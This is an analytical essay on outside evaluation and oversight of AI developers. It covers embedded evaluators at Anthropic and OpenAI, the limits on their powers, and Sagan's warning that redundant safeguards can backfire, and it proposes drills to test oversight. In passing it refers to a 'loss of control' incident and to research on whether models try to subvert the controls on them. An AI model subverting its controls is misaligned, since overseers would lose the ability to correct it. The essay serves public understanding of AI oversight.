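Governments have stopped AI services with laws written for other purposes. The United States used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Italy used privacy law in 2023 to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is California's, and no court has tested it. A court may be able to order a company to make changes, but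 usually long after the harm has occurred.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match it. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models itself and stands to gain from wider access, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

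Anthropic began with METR, an outside evaluator, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

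These terms are better than those METR had for an earlier review of several developers. In that review, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish its results.

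Paying evaluators without creating a conflict of interest is harder. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid the conflict, but they have far less to spend than the companies they examine.

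OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to and can withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

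Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot is due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment and will have access that it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

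The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that one of these was as dangerous as the research model in the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three said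 that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to stop. METR's ability to publish is still a constraint, because ending its access after a critical report would attract attention. But publication constrains Anthropic only if customers, investors or officials act on what they read.

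| Outside body | Access | Who appoints and pays | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | A public authority with public money | Can require withdrawal from the EU market |
| US government | 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Public officials with public money | Has used export controls to restrict access |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Enough to check the developer's compliance | The developer hires them | None |
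| Auditors under the White House accord | No binding standard | Each company makes its own arrangements | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with exceptions | Anthropic chooses; the funding of nonprofit evaluators is unsettled | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI chooses; Transluce takes no payment | None, but Transluce can go to a board committee |

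The evaluators who see the most of an AI system have to persuade someone else to act, and the authorities that can act depend largely on what developers choose to show them.

### When extra safeguards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. He was writing about proposals made after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to post more guards at nuclear sites. His argument applies to both backups and inspectors.

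First, a safeguard can itself cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Suppose each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help thieves, and one such guard is enough for a theft to succeed. Going from 10 guards to 100 raises the chance of having a traitor from 1% to 9.5%. Even if the extra guards cut the chance of a successful outside attack from 5% to 1%, the total risk rises from about 6% to about 10%.

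Recent outages support Sagan on this point. Amazon's backup programs set off its 2025 outage, and the CrowdStrike crash came from software that customers had installed for protection. For AI, extra copies of a model pose a greater danger than evaluators do. Six METR employees add little to the number of people who could betray a company with thousands of staff, but each new organisation that stores the weights brings its own staff and security weaknesses.

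Second, people may take less care when they think someone else is checking. If one reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous faults, two equally careful, independent reviewers would together miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 35%, together they would miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. OpenAI has reduced the temptation to rely on others by giving its assessors different tasks, but a danger that none of those tasks covers may go unreviewed.

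Third, people may take more risks because they have a backup, and so lose the safety it added. The space shuttle's boosters had a second rubber seal behind the first, and managers who knew the first could erode kept launching, partly because they counted on the second. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

Outside evaluation may similarly tempt AI developers to take more risks. According to Reuters, AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. If evaluation halved the risk of each release but led companies to release three times as many models, the total risk would rise by 50%.

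The three dangers Sagan describes have different remedies: backups that share as little as possible with the main system, a named person who must act on each warning, and a limit on how much a company may speed up because it has been checked. His argument does not show that AI needs fewer safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written by would-be evaluators, acknowledges that their work "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

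### The evidence on audits and backups

Backups reduce ordinary losses, as they did in the AWS outage and the suspension of Fable 5, but in both cases most of the industry was still working normally. No AI failure has yet forced all of a leading developer's customers to move at once, so there is no direct evidence of how backups would perform in an extreme event.

The best evidence on audits comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard,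 and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

That result counts against the Illinois law and the White House accord, which let companies choose their own auditors. California's new process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring mention, may make auditors more competent without making them less dependent on their clients. The comparison is limited because auditors have no test for a model's hidden dangers that is as simple as measuring smoke from a chimney.

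Some evidence also suggests that supervisors who can give orders reduce risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that American banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loan portfolios than similar banks and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly. Close supervision of the largest banks did not prevent the crisis of 2008, however, so the study is better evidence that supervision reduces moderate losses than that it prevents the worst ones.

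No study has measured whether audits, embedded evaluators or spare models reduce extreme losses from AI, and waiting for catastrophes would be a poor way to find out. Suppose a catastrophe would happen every 100 years on average without audits and every 200 years with them. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without audits and 95% with them, so such a decade would provide almost no evidence about whether the audits worked.

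Regulators could learn more from drills. They could ask several banks to switch off their main AI model on the same day, then measure how long each bank took to resume work, how many more mistakes the bank made, and whether the backup provider had enough capacity for all of them. To test outside oversight, they could plant a harmless fault in a model under development and record whether the evaluators found it, how long the evaluators took, and whether anyone stopped the model once the fault was reported.
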